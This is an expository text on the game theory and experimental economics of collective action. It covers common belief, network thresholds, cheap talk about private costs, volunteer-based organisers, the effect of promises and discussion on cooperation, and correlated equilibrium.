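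If joint action is an equilibrium when the payoffs are common knowledge, and each player would strictly lose by changing alone, then it remains an equilibrium under common *p*-belief when *p* is high enough. For Nora and Sam, any *p* above two thirds is high enough.

Morris and Shin show that this can fail when people have a continuous range of options. Two friends want to meet on a street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather, but mainly want to stand as close together as possible. One sees the weather, while the other has a forecast that is right 99% of the time. On a dry day, the first friend moves slightly towards the restaurant in case the forecast was wrong. The second expects this and adjusts, the first adjusts in turn, and so on. In the only equilibria, both go to the same spot whatever the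 weather. If they could choose only the bar or the restaurant, they couldn't make these small adjustments, and they could choose according to the weather. A group with imperfect communication may therefore do better with a few clear options.

### Four tenants around a courtyard

In larger groups, it also matters who has heard about whom. *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (Chwe, 1999) models a group in which each person has a threshold, the total number of participants they require before they will join. People know the thresholds of those who talk to them, and which of those people talk to each other. They join only if they are certain that enough others will.

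Suppose four tenants live in the north, east, south and west flats around a courtyard. Each is willing to join a rent strike if at least two of the others do. Each has talked only to the neighbours on either side.

North knows that she, East and West are willing, which makes three, but she has heard nothing about South. If South were unwilling to strike at all, East would know this. East would then know of only two willing people, herself and North, and would stay out because she has heard nothing about West. North can't rule this out, so she can't count on East. For the same reason she can't count on West, so she doesn't strike. The other three reason in the same way, so nobody strikes even though every tenant knows that enough people are willing.

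If all six pairs had talked and everyone knew it, North would know that all four were willing and that the others knew this too. All four could then strike. Nobody striking would still be an equilibrium, but Chwe assumes that the group reaches the equilibrium with the most participation. The model therefore shows the most participation a network makes possible, and actual participation may be lower.

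The number of conversations matters less than their pattern. In a network that Chwe calls a kite, three tenants all talk to each other, and the fourth talks to only one of them:

| | Ring | Kite | Everyone talks to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Willing people each tenant knows of, including themselves | 3 | 2 to 4 | 4 |
| Tenants who strike | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The ring fails because Chwe's people insist on certainty. Suppose instead that the tenants think anyone they haven't heard about is 90% likely to be willing, and that each plans to strike if both next-door neighbours are willing. East and West will then strike if South is willing, so North is 90% sure that all four will. The ring works too if she can accept a 10% risk of striking alone, but not if she needs to be 95% sure because striking alone could get her evicted.

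The model may explain why close friendships seem to matter for protest, even though news travels faster between acquaintances because close friends mostly know the same people. Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, cites a study of volunteers for the 1964 Freedom Summer civil rights campaign in Mississippi, which found that people with a close tie to another potential participant were more likely to take part, while weak ties made no difference. He explains this by saying that close friends know each other's friends, so their willingness can become common knowledge among them. In his model, this advantage holds when thresholds are low, but scattered ties work better when many participants are needed. The evidence is only suggestive, since friends also put pressure on each other. The effect of close ties also disappeared when the analysis included membership of organizations, though Chwe thinks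 close ties and membership may both indicate belonging to a group whose willingness is common knowledge.

In some networks, people may fail to coordinate however widely they share information. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026) studies people who need to act together only with their immediate neighbours, and who see the evidence of everybody within some distance. In an endless line, nobody acts if acting requires high confidence, however large that distance is. On a two-dimensional grid, people can coordinate once the distance is large enough. Neighbours in a line see almost the same evidence, but each always has one piece that the other can't predict, and this doubt passes from person to person. On a grid, each neighbour has many pieces that the other can't see, but their average is predictable.

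### One meeting or many private messages

If the four tenants met in the courtyard and each said they were willing, they would need no further conversations. Six private conversations would work as well only if each tenant also knew that the others had talked to each other. A group of 100 has 4,950 pairs, and no one could keep track of who had spoken to whom.

A meeting doesn't create common knowledge in the strictest sense, because someone may not have been listening. But common *p*-belief often suffices, and people at a meeting can see who is listening. Chwe suggests that this is one reason assemblies often sit in inward-facing circles. He also notes that censors usually crack down hardest on public communication.

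Several smaller meetings may not be a good substitute for one that everyone attends. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, finds that the failure in the email game can persist when more than two players meet publicly but never all together.

Chwe looked for the effect of publicity in American television advertising. Advertisers paid more per viewer on popular programmes, especially those selling products that people want more when others buy them. This fits the idea that they were paying for viewers to know that many others were watching. But beer dominated his sample of such products, so he concedes that the result may instead reflect something about beer drinkers.

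The Senegalese experiment can't settle the matter either, because farmers at the public meetings learned the others' plans and, at the same time, learned that everyone had heard them. Testing this would require giving some groups the same information in private.

Chwe's model also assumes that people report their thresholds truthfully. A tenant who wants the strike to happen but does not intend to join might claim to be willing, and a public meeting would only spread the false claim more effectively.

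## Talk about private costs and benefits

A tenant who exaggerates her willingness to strike is lying about a plan. People can also lie about facts only they know, such as what it would cost them to help, how much they want the result, or how promising a project is. A group needs these facts to decide whether a project is worth doing and who should do the work.

People can be tempted to overstate or understate the benefits. *Group size and common value public goods* gives the example of a co-author who privately doubts that a paper is any good but talks up its prospects so that the others put in more work. But when people are dividing a bill, each does better to sound unenthusiastic so that the others pay more.

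### How a small side benefit can make honesty impossible

*Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002) considers two firms that must each decide whether to invest in a new technology. A firm that invests earns 100 if the other also invests, and nothing otherwise. Investing costs firm B 90, and both firms know this. Firm A's cost is 90 with 80% probability and 110 with 20% probability, and only A knows which it is. If A's cost is 110, it won't invest, regardless of what B does.

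Without talk, neither firm invests. Even if A always invested when its cost was 90, B would have an 80% chance of gaining 10 from investing and a 20% chance of losing 90, an average loss of 10.

Now suppose A can announce its cost before the firms decide. Whether this helps depends on how each firm's investment affects the other, which economists call a spillover. If B's investment costs A 1 even when A doesn't invest, A has no reason to lie, because with a cost of 110 it would rather B didn't invest. B can therefore believe A, and both invest whenever A's cost is 90.

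If the spillover is a gain of 1 instead, firm A wants B to invest even when A's own cost is 110, so it would claim a cost of 90 either way. B then learns nothing from the claim, and neither firm ever invests, even though joint investment would now earn each firm 11 instead of 9.

A's claim is not self-signalling. Farrell's reply to Aumann, that the speaker may not have decided yet, doesn't help here because A's cost is already fixed when it speaks. Baliga and Morris prove that talk conveys no information when the listener has only two actions and the speaker wants the listener to take the same one whatever the private facts are.

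### When others' contributions always help

Members of a group usually want the others to contribute, so the firms' problem should be common, though it may be worse in some groups than in others. *The efficacy of cheap talk in collective action problems* (Kenkel, 2019) finds that honesty is hardest when every contribution makes the project more valuable. People then say whatever will make the others give the most, and nobody has reason to believe them. Talk may help when some contributions are worth nothing, as with a threshold public good. If four people must act and only two are willing, even the most selfish member gains nothing from persuading those two to go ahead, so talk can save the two from wasting their effort.

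It also matters whether the group can keep non-contributors from enjoying the good. Chang (2020), in *Should the Talk be Cheap in Contribution Games?*, compares a public good with a club good, which only contributors can use. Suppose four neighbours consider setting up a workshop that only paying members may use. Membership costs €60, and the workshop gets better as more people join. It is worth €40 per member to Ana, so €80 if it has two members and €120 if it has three. It is worth €35 per member to Ben, €17 to Carl and €10 to Dora. Nobody knows the others' figures. They talk in rounds, and anyone who has dropped out stays out:

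1. With four members, joining is worthwhile for anyone whose figure is at least €15. Ana, Ben and Carl say they are in, and Dora says she is out.
2. With three members, the figure has to be at least €20, so Carl withdraws.
3. With two members, it has to be at least €30. Ana and Ben both stay in, pay €60 each, and get benefits worth €80 and €70.

Dora has no reason to pretend she will join, because even if all four joined, she would pay €60 for something worth €40 to her. But if anyone could use the workshop without paying, she would want as many members as possible and would say she was joining, however much it was worth to her.

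Chang proves that enough rounds of this kind of talk can achieve an efficient result for a club good without anyone paying more than the good is worth to them, which binding contributions can't do. If each of the four valued the workshop at between €15 and €20, it would be worthwhile only if all of them joined, and nobody would risk being the first to pay. If they are only talking, they can all say yes and still withdraw.

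For a public good, Chang finds that talk conveys no information in equilibria where everyone follows the same strategy and people who value the good more are at least as ready to contribute. The proof also relies on every extra contributor making the good more valuable to the others, which is Kenkel's hard case. The two studies relax different assumptions in their easier cases. In Kenkel's, some contributions are wasted but everyone still benefits from the good, whereas in Chang's, people who don't contribute get nothing but every contribution still adds value.

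### How honest people are when lying pays

In *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*, Cox and Stoddard (2018) had people play a game in groups of three. Each player had one token per round, which they could keep or give. Giving a token was equally likely to return 1.1 tokens to each of the three players or nothing. Before deciding, each player privately saw a hint, "high" or "low", that was right 80% of the time, and then sent the word "high" or "low" to the other two.

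If all three hints were high and everyone knew it, the expected return to the giver would be 1.08 tokens, so even a selfish player would give. But a player with a low hint does better to report "high", because this may persuade the others to give. In theory, then, nobody should believe the messages and nobody should give.

Players with a high hint reported it truthfully 98% of the time, and players with a low hint 89% of the time. Of the 96 players, 75 told the truth in all ten rounds. Honesty did not decline towards the end, when few or no rounds remained in which a lie could be caught. Players also mostly believed what they heard. In 84% of decisions, they followed the majority of their three pieces of information, giving when at least two were favourable. This was generous as well as trusting, since with two high hints and one low one, the giver's expected return is only 0.88 tokens.

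Cox and Stoddard then made lying more profitable. Suppose the others are truthful and follow the majority. A lie from a player with a low hint makes a difference only if the other two have different hints, in which case it persuades both to give. In the original game, the lie earns the player an average of

0.2 × 0.32 × 2 × 1.1 = 0.14 tokens.

Here 0.2 is the chance that the return is high despite the low hint, 0.32 is the chance that the other two hints then differ, and the other two tokens return 1.1 each. In one new version, a token returned 0.8 or 0.3 to each player instead of 1.1 or nothing, so players always gained from the others' gifts. In the second, hints were right only 70% of the time. The average gain from lying rose to 0.26 tokens in the first version and 0.28 in the second.

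Players with a low hint lied significantly more often in both new versions. Messages still influenced the others but improved decisions less. Giving after mostly favourable information declined over the rounds, unlike in the original game. The theory therefore correctly predicts the direction of the change but greatly overestimates how much people lie. Even the original result may depend on how the experimenters ask, because players were substantially less truthful when they had to decide in advance what they would say for each possible hint.

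### Yes, no, and a free conversation

When a project needs a minimum total contribution, even a yes-or-no message can be useful in theory. *On the Limits of Cheap Talk for Public Good Provision* (Costa and Moreira, 2012) studies two people who can share the cost of a project. Suppose the project costs €120 and is worth between €0 and €100 to each person, with all values equally likely. Each person knows only their own value.

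If the two can't talk, neither will pay half the cost, which is €60. Even someone who values the project at the full €100 would have to be at least 60% sure that the other will pay €60. But nobody pays €60 for something worth less than that to them, so the chance that the other will pay is at most 40%. Costa and Moreira cite a proof by Agastya and colleagues that, with values distributed like this, no other division of the cost works either.

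Now suppose each person first says yes or no to the project. If each says yes only when the project is worth at least €60 to them, and each pays €60 if both say yes, neither gains by lying. The project then goes ahead 16% of the time, although it would be worth doing 32% of the time. The missed cases are those where one person values it below €60 but the two values still total at least €120, such as €90 and €40.

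If they stated their values instead of saying yes or no, and the person who valued the project at €90 had to pay more than half, he would have a reason to understate his value so that the other paid more. Costa and Moreira prove that when high values are no more common than low ones, no finite set of messages that people use truthfully makes the project more likely to go ahead than a simple yes or no. In their experiments, players with more messages used them much as if they could only say yes or no. Contrary to the theory, people also paid without talking, and talking did not make the project more likely to go ahead. Talking helped mainly by reducing the money people wasted on projects that failed.

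Palfrey and Rosenthal (1991), in *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game*, found similar evidence in groups of three, where everyone benefited if at least two members contributed. Without messages, players' behaviour fitted the theory well. When players could send one of two messages, listeners relied heavily on them, but speakers did not use them very systematically, and the results were mixed.

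Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy (2017), in *How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games*, again studied groups of three in which two had to contribute, but now only each member knew their own cost of contributing. They compared letting members choose between two messages, choose from a larger set of numbers, or chat in free text. For each, they calculated the largest efficiency gain possible in theory. Only chat produced significant gains, and these reached the theoretical maximum.

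The extra information that chat can carry may not be the only reason it helps, since numerical messages also let people say more about their costs. When three people send messages simultaneously, they can all say yes and still not know which of them should stand down. In a chat, they can settle this. This is only a possible explanation, and such a conversation is far easier in a group of three than in a group of 300.

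### An organisation that can only ask

A larger group could have an organiser do the same job. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) ask what an organisation can achieve if it can't see members' costs and can't pay or force members to act. It can only collect messages and then recommend an action to each member.

Suppose three neighbours want a street party, and at least two of them must each give up an afternoon to prepare it. The party is worth €80 to each. An afternoon's work costs each of them between €0 and €100, with all amounts equally likely, and each knows only their own cost.

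If they decide separately, each will work when their cost is below some cutoff. The cutoff equals €80 times the chance that exactly one of the other two works, because a person's work makes a difference only in that case. This gives a cutoff of €37.50. The party takes place 32% of the time, and 44% of the time one person works alone and the party doesn't take place.

An organiser could draw two names at random. Each neighbour would have a two-thirds chance of being picked to work, so even someone with the highest possible cost would expect to lose only €67 for a party worth €80. All three would agree to the draw beforehand. But someone whose afternoon was worth €95 would refuse to work if picked.

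Battaglini and Palfrey therefore require the scheme to be honest and obedient. If the others tell the truth and follow their recommendations, each member must do best by doing the same. Members also must not gain by lying first and then ignoring the recommendation. Their "volunteer-based organization" meets these conditions:

1. Each member tells the organiser whether they volunteer.
2. If there are too few volunteers, the organiser asks nobody to work.
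3. If there are enough, the organiser randomly picks exactly as many as the job needs and asks only them.

A volunteer the organiser picks will do the work, because she knows the party will fail without her and is worth more to her than the afternoon. Deciding whether to volunteer is harder. Her offer makes the party possible if exactly one of the others volunteers, but if both do, the party would have happened anyway and she has taken on a two-thirds chance of having to work for it. The possible gain and the risk of unnecessary work balance at a cost of about €56, so anyone with a lower cost volunteers.

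The party now takes place 59% of the time instead of 32%, and no one's work is wasted. Because people know this, they volunteer at higher costs than they would accept on their own. A group that could force people to work would do better still, but Battaglini and Palfrey prove that in large groups no honest and obedient scheme does appreciably better. They also note that in several experiments, players who could talk before deciding came up with similar arrangements by themselves.

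### What organising changes in a large group

As a group grows, its chance of success depends on how quickly the number of people it needs grows with it. Suppose a group of *n* members needs *m* of them to act. The threshold is *m* growing in proportion to *n*^(2/3), so that *m* quadruples when the group becomes eight times as large. If *m* grows more slowly, the chance of success can approach 100% even without an organisation. If it grows faster, the chance falls to zero.

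The power of two thirds comes from the chance of being decisive:

1. Without an organisation, a person acts only if their cost is below the benefit times the chance that their action decides the outcome.
2. When a large group needs *m* people, that chance is at most roughly proportional to 1/√*m*.
3. Battaglini and Palfrey assume that some members have costs close to zero. The share of members whose cost is low enough to act is then also at most proportional to 1/√*m*, so the number who act is at most proportional to *n*/√*m*.
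4. For this to keep up with *m*, *m* can't grow faster than *n*^(2/3).

More surprisingly, the dividing line is the same for a volunteer-based organisation and every other honest and obedient scheme. An organiser can promise not to call on more volunteers than necessary, but that promise helps little in a very large group. If the group has only just enough volunteers, the organiser will call on nearly all of them, so volunteering costs almost as much as acting.

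At finite sizes, however, an organisation can make a great difference. Suppose a fifth of the members must act, with the same benefit and range of costs as for the street party. Battaglini and Palfrey's formulas then give these chances of success:

| Members | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People needed | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| No organisation, best symmetric equilibrium | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| Volunteer-based organisation | 79% | 40% | 0.5% |

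In the unorganised groups of 100 and 1,000, the chance of success is exactly zero, because each member's chance of being decisive is too low to justify even a small cost. In the organised group of 1,000, about 17% of members volunteer, but the group needs 20%, so it very rarely succeeds.

The decline is much slower if the number needed grows more slowly than the group. In one of Battaglini and Palfrey's examples, a group of 200 needs about 18 people and a group of 10,000 needs about 500. Every group of 200 or more fails without an organisation, but with one, even a group of 10,000 succeeds more than 20% of the time. These results are theoretical, and Battaglini and Palfrey leave it to future experiments to test whether real groups do as well.

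In this model, a group's size also affects whether it organises. Running an organisation has a cost per member, and as a group grows, the benefits of organising eventually become too small to justify that cost. Groups above a certain size therefore don't organise, and their chance of success drops abruptly. This is another reason for Olson's view that large groups do worse, though the critical size could be quite large.

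Battaglini and Palfrey conclude that very large societies need some form of coercion or taxation, except where the number of people needed grows slowly enough. But their conclusion depends on some members having costs higher than the benefit. If the benefit is greater than anyone's cost, private costs no longer matter and the members only have to settle who will act. The organiser can pick people at random and they will all obey, so the group always succeeds, whatever its size.

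An organiser can sometimes create this situation by dividing up the work. In the group of 1,000, someone whose afternoon is worth €95 would not give it up for a benefit of €80. If half an afternoon costs half as much, it costs nobody more than €50. The organiser could then ask 400 randomly chosen members for half an afternoon each instead of 200 for a whole one. All 400 would rather help than let the project fail, so a group that would almost always have failed would succeed every time. This works only for jobs that people can divide without much extra effort.

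## Why people often cooperate after talking

Talk can help when it gives people information that changes which choice is best for them. In the four-player public goods dilemma, no information can change the best choice for a player who cares only about tokens, because keeping them is the dominant action. Theory therefore predicts that prior discussion will make no difference, even when players know the game will last ten rounds. Yet on average, people in experiments cooperate much more after talking.

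### How large the effect is

David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis combined 37 studies of social dilemmas, which include games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods dilemma. *Not Just Babble* (Bochet and Putterman, 2004) reports that face-to-face communication increased cooperation more than any other variable Sally compared, including the size of the gain from cooperating and the number of rounds. Communication raised the cooperation rate by roughly 40 percentage points.

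Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, measured the effect of talking on cooperation in standard deviations, to compare games with different scales. The average effect was 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who has talked cooperates more than 84% of people who haven't. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face talk but only 0.46 for written messages. It was also stronger in larger groups, perhaps because larger groups that can't talk cooperate less and so have more room to improve.

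More recently, the *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* by Jin, Spadaro and Balliet reported a smaller average effect of 0.46, from 191 comparisons in 76 studies. A shift towards typed messages in recent experiments could explain part of the difference. The effects also varied widely, and their spread suggests that talking would fail to help, or would even reduce cooperation, in about one new comparison in five.

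Talk helped more where people's interests conflicted more. Jin and colleagues measure conflict by dividing what each player gains when everyone cooperates by the difference between the best and worst payoffs in the game. A lower number means a sharper conflict. In the four-player game it is (16 − 10)/(22 − 4), or one third. For each 0.1 drop in this number, the effect of talk grows by about 0.1 standard deviations. If talk worked only by passing on believable information, we would expect it to help less when interests conflict more, since people then have more reason to lie.

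### Agreements with and without penalties

Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that agreements are only words unless they are backed by force. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this with a laboratory version of a fishery or shared pasture. Each participant divided tokens between an outside investment, which paid 5 cents per token, and a shared resource, which became less profitable as the group put more into it. A participant's best choice depended on what the others did, but theory predicts that selfish players will overuse the resource whether or not they can talk.

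*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports results that depended on how many tokens people had. Participants played ten rounds in silence. Before each later round, they talked face to face, then returned to their terminals and decided in private. Afterwards they learned the group's total but not who had done what. With 10 tokens each, groups earned 37% of the maximum without talking and almost 100% when they talked. People exceeded the agreed amount in only 19 of 368 decisions (5%).

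With 25 tokens each, people were more tempted to cheat. Groups that couldn't talk earned −3% of the maximum, so they would have done slightly better by leaving the resource alone. Groups that talked earned 62% on average, but earnings varied widely between groups. People broke their agreements 13% of the time.

People used the discussions to work out the best joint plan, promise to follow it and scold anyone who broke that promise. They didn't know who the culprit was, so they made remarks such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon." These remarks cost the culprit no money, but they often brought the culprit's investment back to the agreed amount.

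In other sessions with 25 tokens, participants could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. The results were:

| Rules | Share of the maximum earned | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk and no fines | −3% | −3% |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 62% |
| Fines but no talk | 39% | no gain left |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 69% |
| Groups that agreed on their own fines | 93% | – |

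Fines alone achieved little, partly because some fined players took revenge on whoever they suspected of fining them. Adding fines to talk looks more useful, but the comparison is not exact because the groups with fines talked only once, while the groups without them talked before every round. After costs, the difference is only 7 percentage points.

Six groups of experienced participants had the chance to set their own rules. The four that agreed on a plan and a scale of fines earned 93%, and the other two earned 56%. Groups that can reach an agreement may be more cooperative to begin with, so this comparison may also overstate the effect of the fines.

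### Chat, numbers and ready-made promises

Bochet, Page and Putterman ran a similar comparison with the four-player game used here, except that players had 10 experimental dollars a round instead of tokens. Groups stayed together for ten rounds. Before playing, some groups talked face to face and others typed in an anonymous chat room. Contributions were close to 100% in both cases, with no statistically significant difference. Letting players fine one another as well brought no further improvement.

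Chat worked almost as well as meeting in person, so people don't need to see faces or hear voices to cooperate. Seeing faces isn't enough, either. Bochet and Putterman describe an experiment by Brosig, Ockenfels and Weimann (2003) in which a video conference with sound worked almost as well as a meeting, but groups whose members could see one another on screen and not talk cooperated less.

In another version of the four-player game, players could type only the number of dollars they might give. They had up to 90 seconds to revise it after seeing the others' numbers. Average contributions were no higher than without communication, and an earlier experiment by Wilson and Sell (1997) had the same result.

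Players didn't ignore the numbers, however. Among groups that exchanged numbers, the most cooperative gave more than the most cooperative silent groups, and the least cooperative gave less than the least cooperative silent groups. Early deception may explain part of this wider spread. For each dollar that contributions fell short of announcements in the first four rounds, players gave on average about 95 cents less per round in rounds five to nine. But a group with several determined free-riders would have both more early lies and lower giving later, even if the lies had no effect.

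People can make a promise with words but not with bare numbers. To test whether this mattered, Bochet and Putterman let each player follow the numbers with a ready-made statement, either promising to give a particular amount or declining to promise. The promises did not significantly raise contributions when players had no way to punish each other.

Promises helped when a player could pay 25 cents to fine someone else a dollar. Contributions and earnings were then higher than in the five other versions that Bochet and Putterman compared, although some of the differences were only marginally significant. Players punished a broken promise more heavily than a failure to give the announced amount. Bochet and Putterman estimate that someone who promised 10 dollars and gave nothing, while the others gave everything, would lose almost 9 dollars in fines, more than the 6 dollars gained by keeping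 the money.

The experiment may understate how much promises can help without fines. To avoid misunderstandings, the instructions told players that the computer would not stop them from giving a different amount than they had promised. In every session, some participants chuckled or raised their eyebrows at this, and Bochet and Putterman suspected that it sounded like permission to lie.

### Why talk changes what people do

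Janssen, Tyson and Lee (2014), in *The effect of constrained communication and limited information*, list five possible reasons why talking increases cooperation. People may understand the game better, feel that they belong to a group, make commitments to each other, establish norms, or find out who is likely to cooperate.

Understanding the payoffs better probably helps people cooperate in Ostrom's game, because the group has to work out how much to take. But it can't explain cooperation in the four-player game, where it should lead a selfish player to give less.

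Some of the evidence that commitments help people cooperate comes from a 2006 experiment by Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg, in which anonymous pairs played a game once. The first player could settle for $5 each or trust the second. If trusted, the second player could take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and give the first a good chance of $12. When second players could write a message beforehand in their own words, the share who chose the fairer option rose from 44% to 67%. Charness and Dufwenberg attribute the increase to guilt, arguing that a promise raises the other person's expectations and that people dislike disappointing someone who is counting on them.

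A simpler possibility is that people feel a duty to keep their word, whatever the other person expects. In 2008, Christoph Vanberg tested this against the guilt explanation by giving some participants a new partner after they had exchanged messages. Only the person about to decide knew about the switch, so a new partner who had received a promise from someone else might expect cooperation just as much as the original partner did. Participants cooperated more when they had made the promise themselves. Guilt about disappointing people would not by itself produce this difference, so the result is good evidence that people care about keeping their word, although guilt may still matter in other situations.

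Robyn Dawes, Alphons van de Kragt and John Orbell argued in 1988 that discussion creates a group identity. They randomly divided people into two groups and let each person give up money to provide a larger benefit for others. In some sessions the benefit went to the giver's own group, and in others to the other group. Discussion within a group greatly increased giving when the benefit stayed in the group but not when it went to the other one, so talking doesn't simply make people more generous in general.

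Promises could still explain these results, since people make promises to those they are talking to. But the same researchers found that promises went with higher giving only in groups where everyone had promised. In groups where only some had, those who promised were no more likely to give than those who didn't. If people simply felt a duty to keep their word, those who promised would have been more likely to give in these groups too. The pattern fits better with group identity, or with promises that people consider binding only if everyone makes them.

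*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) compares three explanations for why people cooperate more after talking: talk may make them feel closer, let them bind themselves with promises, or help them judge whether the other person will cooperate. In the experiment, face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. The paper attributes about 41 of those points (74%) to people judging the other person's cooperativeness and acting on that judgement, leaving only about 15 for the other two explanations together.

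That result makes sense if many people are conditional cooperators, who want to give if others do and mainly need to know whom they are dealing with. The proportions may differ in an anonymous chat, which offers fewer clues about the other person. The explanations also depend on one another, because a promise is more informative if some people feel bound by their promises, and reading other people's character is useful only if some of them are willing to cooperate.

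### When a broken promise costs more than six tokens

Suppose that all four players promise to give all ten tokens, and that breaking this promise would feel as bad to each of them as losing 8 tokens. Suppose also that they don't mind breaking a promise to a group in which somebody else has broken theirs. The cost then applies only to a player who keeps the tokens while the other three all give:

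| Other players who give everything | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from keeping, including the cost of a broken promise | 10 | 14 | 18 | 14 |
| Payoff from giving | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

The promise changes only the last column, where it lowers the payoff for keeping from 22 to 14. Everyone giving is now a Nash equilibrium, because a player who kept the tokens would get 14 instead of 16. Everyone keeping is still an equilibrium. The promise has turned the dilemma into a kind of stag hunt, in which each player wants to give if confident that the others will.

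For this to happen, the cost of breaking the promise must be at least 6 tokens, the amount a player gains by keeping instead of giving. If the cost is *g*, giving is worth *g* − 6 more than keeping when the other three all give, and 6 less when any of them doesn't. A player should therefore give if the chance that all three others will give is above 6/*g*. With a cost of 8 tokens, the player must be more than 75% confident that all three will give, which requires about 91% confidence in each if they decide independently. With a cost of 12, the player need only be more than 50% confident that all three will give.

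If breaking a promise always felt worse than losing 6 tokens, whatever the others did, giving would be the dominant action and the group would have no collective action problem. Real groups seem closer to the stag hunt, since people become less willing to give when others break their word.

Talk is still not fully reliable in this stag hunt. "I will give all ten" is now self-committing, because a player who expects the others to believe it and give would rather give too. But it is not self-signalling, because a player who plans to keep the tokens also wants the others to give, which raises that player's payoff from 10 to 14 even after subtracting guilt. Aumann's argument therefore applies, and the players may still doubt each other's promises.

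This is consistent with the theorem that talk can't help when free-riding is dominant, because the theorem's payoffs include everything the players care about. If a player would rather give tokens than break a promise to people who are keeping theirs, free-riding is no longer that player's best choice in every case, even though it still earns them the most tokens.

The standard prediction also assumes that the players all know each other to be selfish. Bochet and Putterman point out that communication can matter once players doubt this. Even a selfish player may then contribute in the early rounds, hoping that cooperative players will keep contributing in return.

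Almost any surprising result could be explained by a hidden feeling, so such an explanation is useful only if it makes predictions that could turn out wrong. Vanberg's experiment tested one prediction by changing who had made the promise while keeping the new partner's hopes the same. Another prediction is that people will break their word more often when they gain more by it, because the gain will outweigh the discomfort of breaking a promise for more of them. This agrees with Ostrom's results, in which the rate of broken agreements rose from 5% to 13% when people had more tokens to cheat with.

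### When promises have little effect

In Charness's prisoner's dilemma in Barcelona, few of the players who announced in writing that they would cooperate actually cooperated. They had not talked with their partners, who could not reply, ask for a promise or complain later about a broken one.

Anonymity alone can't explain the difference between this result and the successful experiments, because the chat groups were anonymous too. Playing only once can't explain it either, because Charness and Dufwenberg's pairs were anonymous and played once, and their messages still had an effect.

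Those second players wrote in their own words, which may be important. In a 2010 follow-up to that experiment, Charness and Dufwenberg let second players send only a ready-made promise or a blank message, and this had much less effect. Someone who ticks a prepared statement may not feel they have given their word. The other person also learns little about the sender, because a cheat can tick the statement as easily as anyone else.

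## Joint plans that follow a shared signal

In a volunteer's dilemma, a person is willing to act once it is clear that nobody else will, so the group mainly needs a way to pick that person rather than a promise from everyone. Suppose two neighbours share a gate that one of them has to lock each night. A locked gate is worth 4 to each of them, and whoever goes out to lock it gives up 1.

If the two players decide separately, they sometimes both go out and sometimes both stay in, and each gets 3 on average in the symmetric equilibrium. If they instead toss a coin each evening to decide who goes, one gets 3 and the other gets 4, so each averages 3.5.

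Neither neighbour gains by ignoring the coin. The neighbour it picks expects the other to stay in, so going out is worth 3 and staying in is worth 0. The neighbour who is not picked expects the gate to be locked, so staying in is worth 4 and going out is worth 3.

A lottery helps more in a larger group. If ten households share the gate and decide separately, each still averages 3, and the gate stays open on 21% of nights. If they draw lots, the gate is always locked and each household goes out one night in ten, for an average of 4 − 0.1 = 3.9.

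### When it pays to follow the signal

The coin and the lottery are examples of a correlated equilibrium, a joint plan that follows a shared signal. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) describes a plan in which chance picks a combination of actions, one per player, with probabilities that everyone knows. Each player learns only their own part. The plan is a correlated equilibrium if every player does best to follow their part when the others follow theirs.

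For each action *a* that a player might be told to take, and each alternative *b*, this means that

Σ *p*(*a*, *s*) × [*u*(*a*, *s*) − *u*(*b*, *s*)] ≥ 0.

*s* stands for what the other players are told, *p*(*a*, *s*) is the chance of *a* and *s* occurring together, and *u* is the player's payoff. The sum runs over every possible *s*. The sum is ½ × (3 − 0) = 1.5 for a neighbour assigned to go out by the coin flip, and ½ × (4 − 3) = 0.5 for one assigned to stay in.

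Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and so is any lottery over several Nash equilibria. Pat and Chris, who disagreed about the opera and the boxing match, could toss a coin and get 1.5 each on average, compared with 0.93 when they announced their plans simultaneously.

The definition of correlated equilibrium assumes that everyone else follows the signal, which people may doubt. A neighbour told to stay in should do so only if the other neighbour is at least 75% likely to go out. In a stag hunt, "everyone joins" and "everyone stays out" are both correlated equilibria, so a signal helps only if people expect each other to follow it.

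Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, review experiments in which people received such recommendations. In games like Pat and Chris's, a device that randomly picked one of the two equilibria helped players avoid missing each other. Duffy and Feltovich (2010) found that players in a game of chicken followed about 75% of recommendations when the plan was a correlated equilibrium and 53% when it wasn't. So people respond to whether obeying is worthwhile, but far from perfectly. Forges and Ray note that it is hard to tell why players disobey, since they may misjudge the probabilities or doubt that their partner is rational.

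### Why no signal produces giving in the token game

In the four-player public goods dilemma, a shared signal can't help players who care only about tokens. Suppose a plan sometimes tells a player to give all ten. The player may learn something from this about what the others will do, but keeping the tokens earns 6 more than giving them no matter what the others do, so the player has no reason to follow the plan.

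In the inequality, every term for "give" is a probability multiplied by −6. The sum can reach zero only if all those probabilities are zero, so no correlated equilibrium includes a recommendation to give. The same holds for smaller gifts, since each token given lowers the giver's payoff by 0.6. More generally, no correlated equilibrium includes a recommendation to play a strictly dominated action, meaning one that always yields a lower payoff than some other action.

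Aumann proved that if players start from the same probabilities, and it is common knowledge that each chooses what is best given their information, their choices always form a correlated equilibrium. So news, custom or coincidence cannot lead such players to give in a one-off token game any more than a deliberate signal can. They will give only if something first changes the payoffs, as a dislike of breaking promises can.

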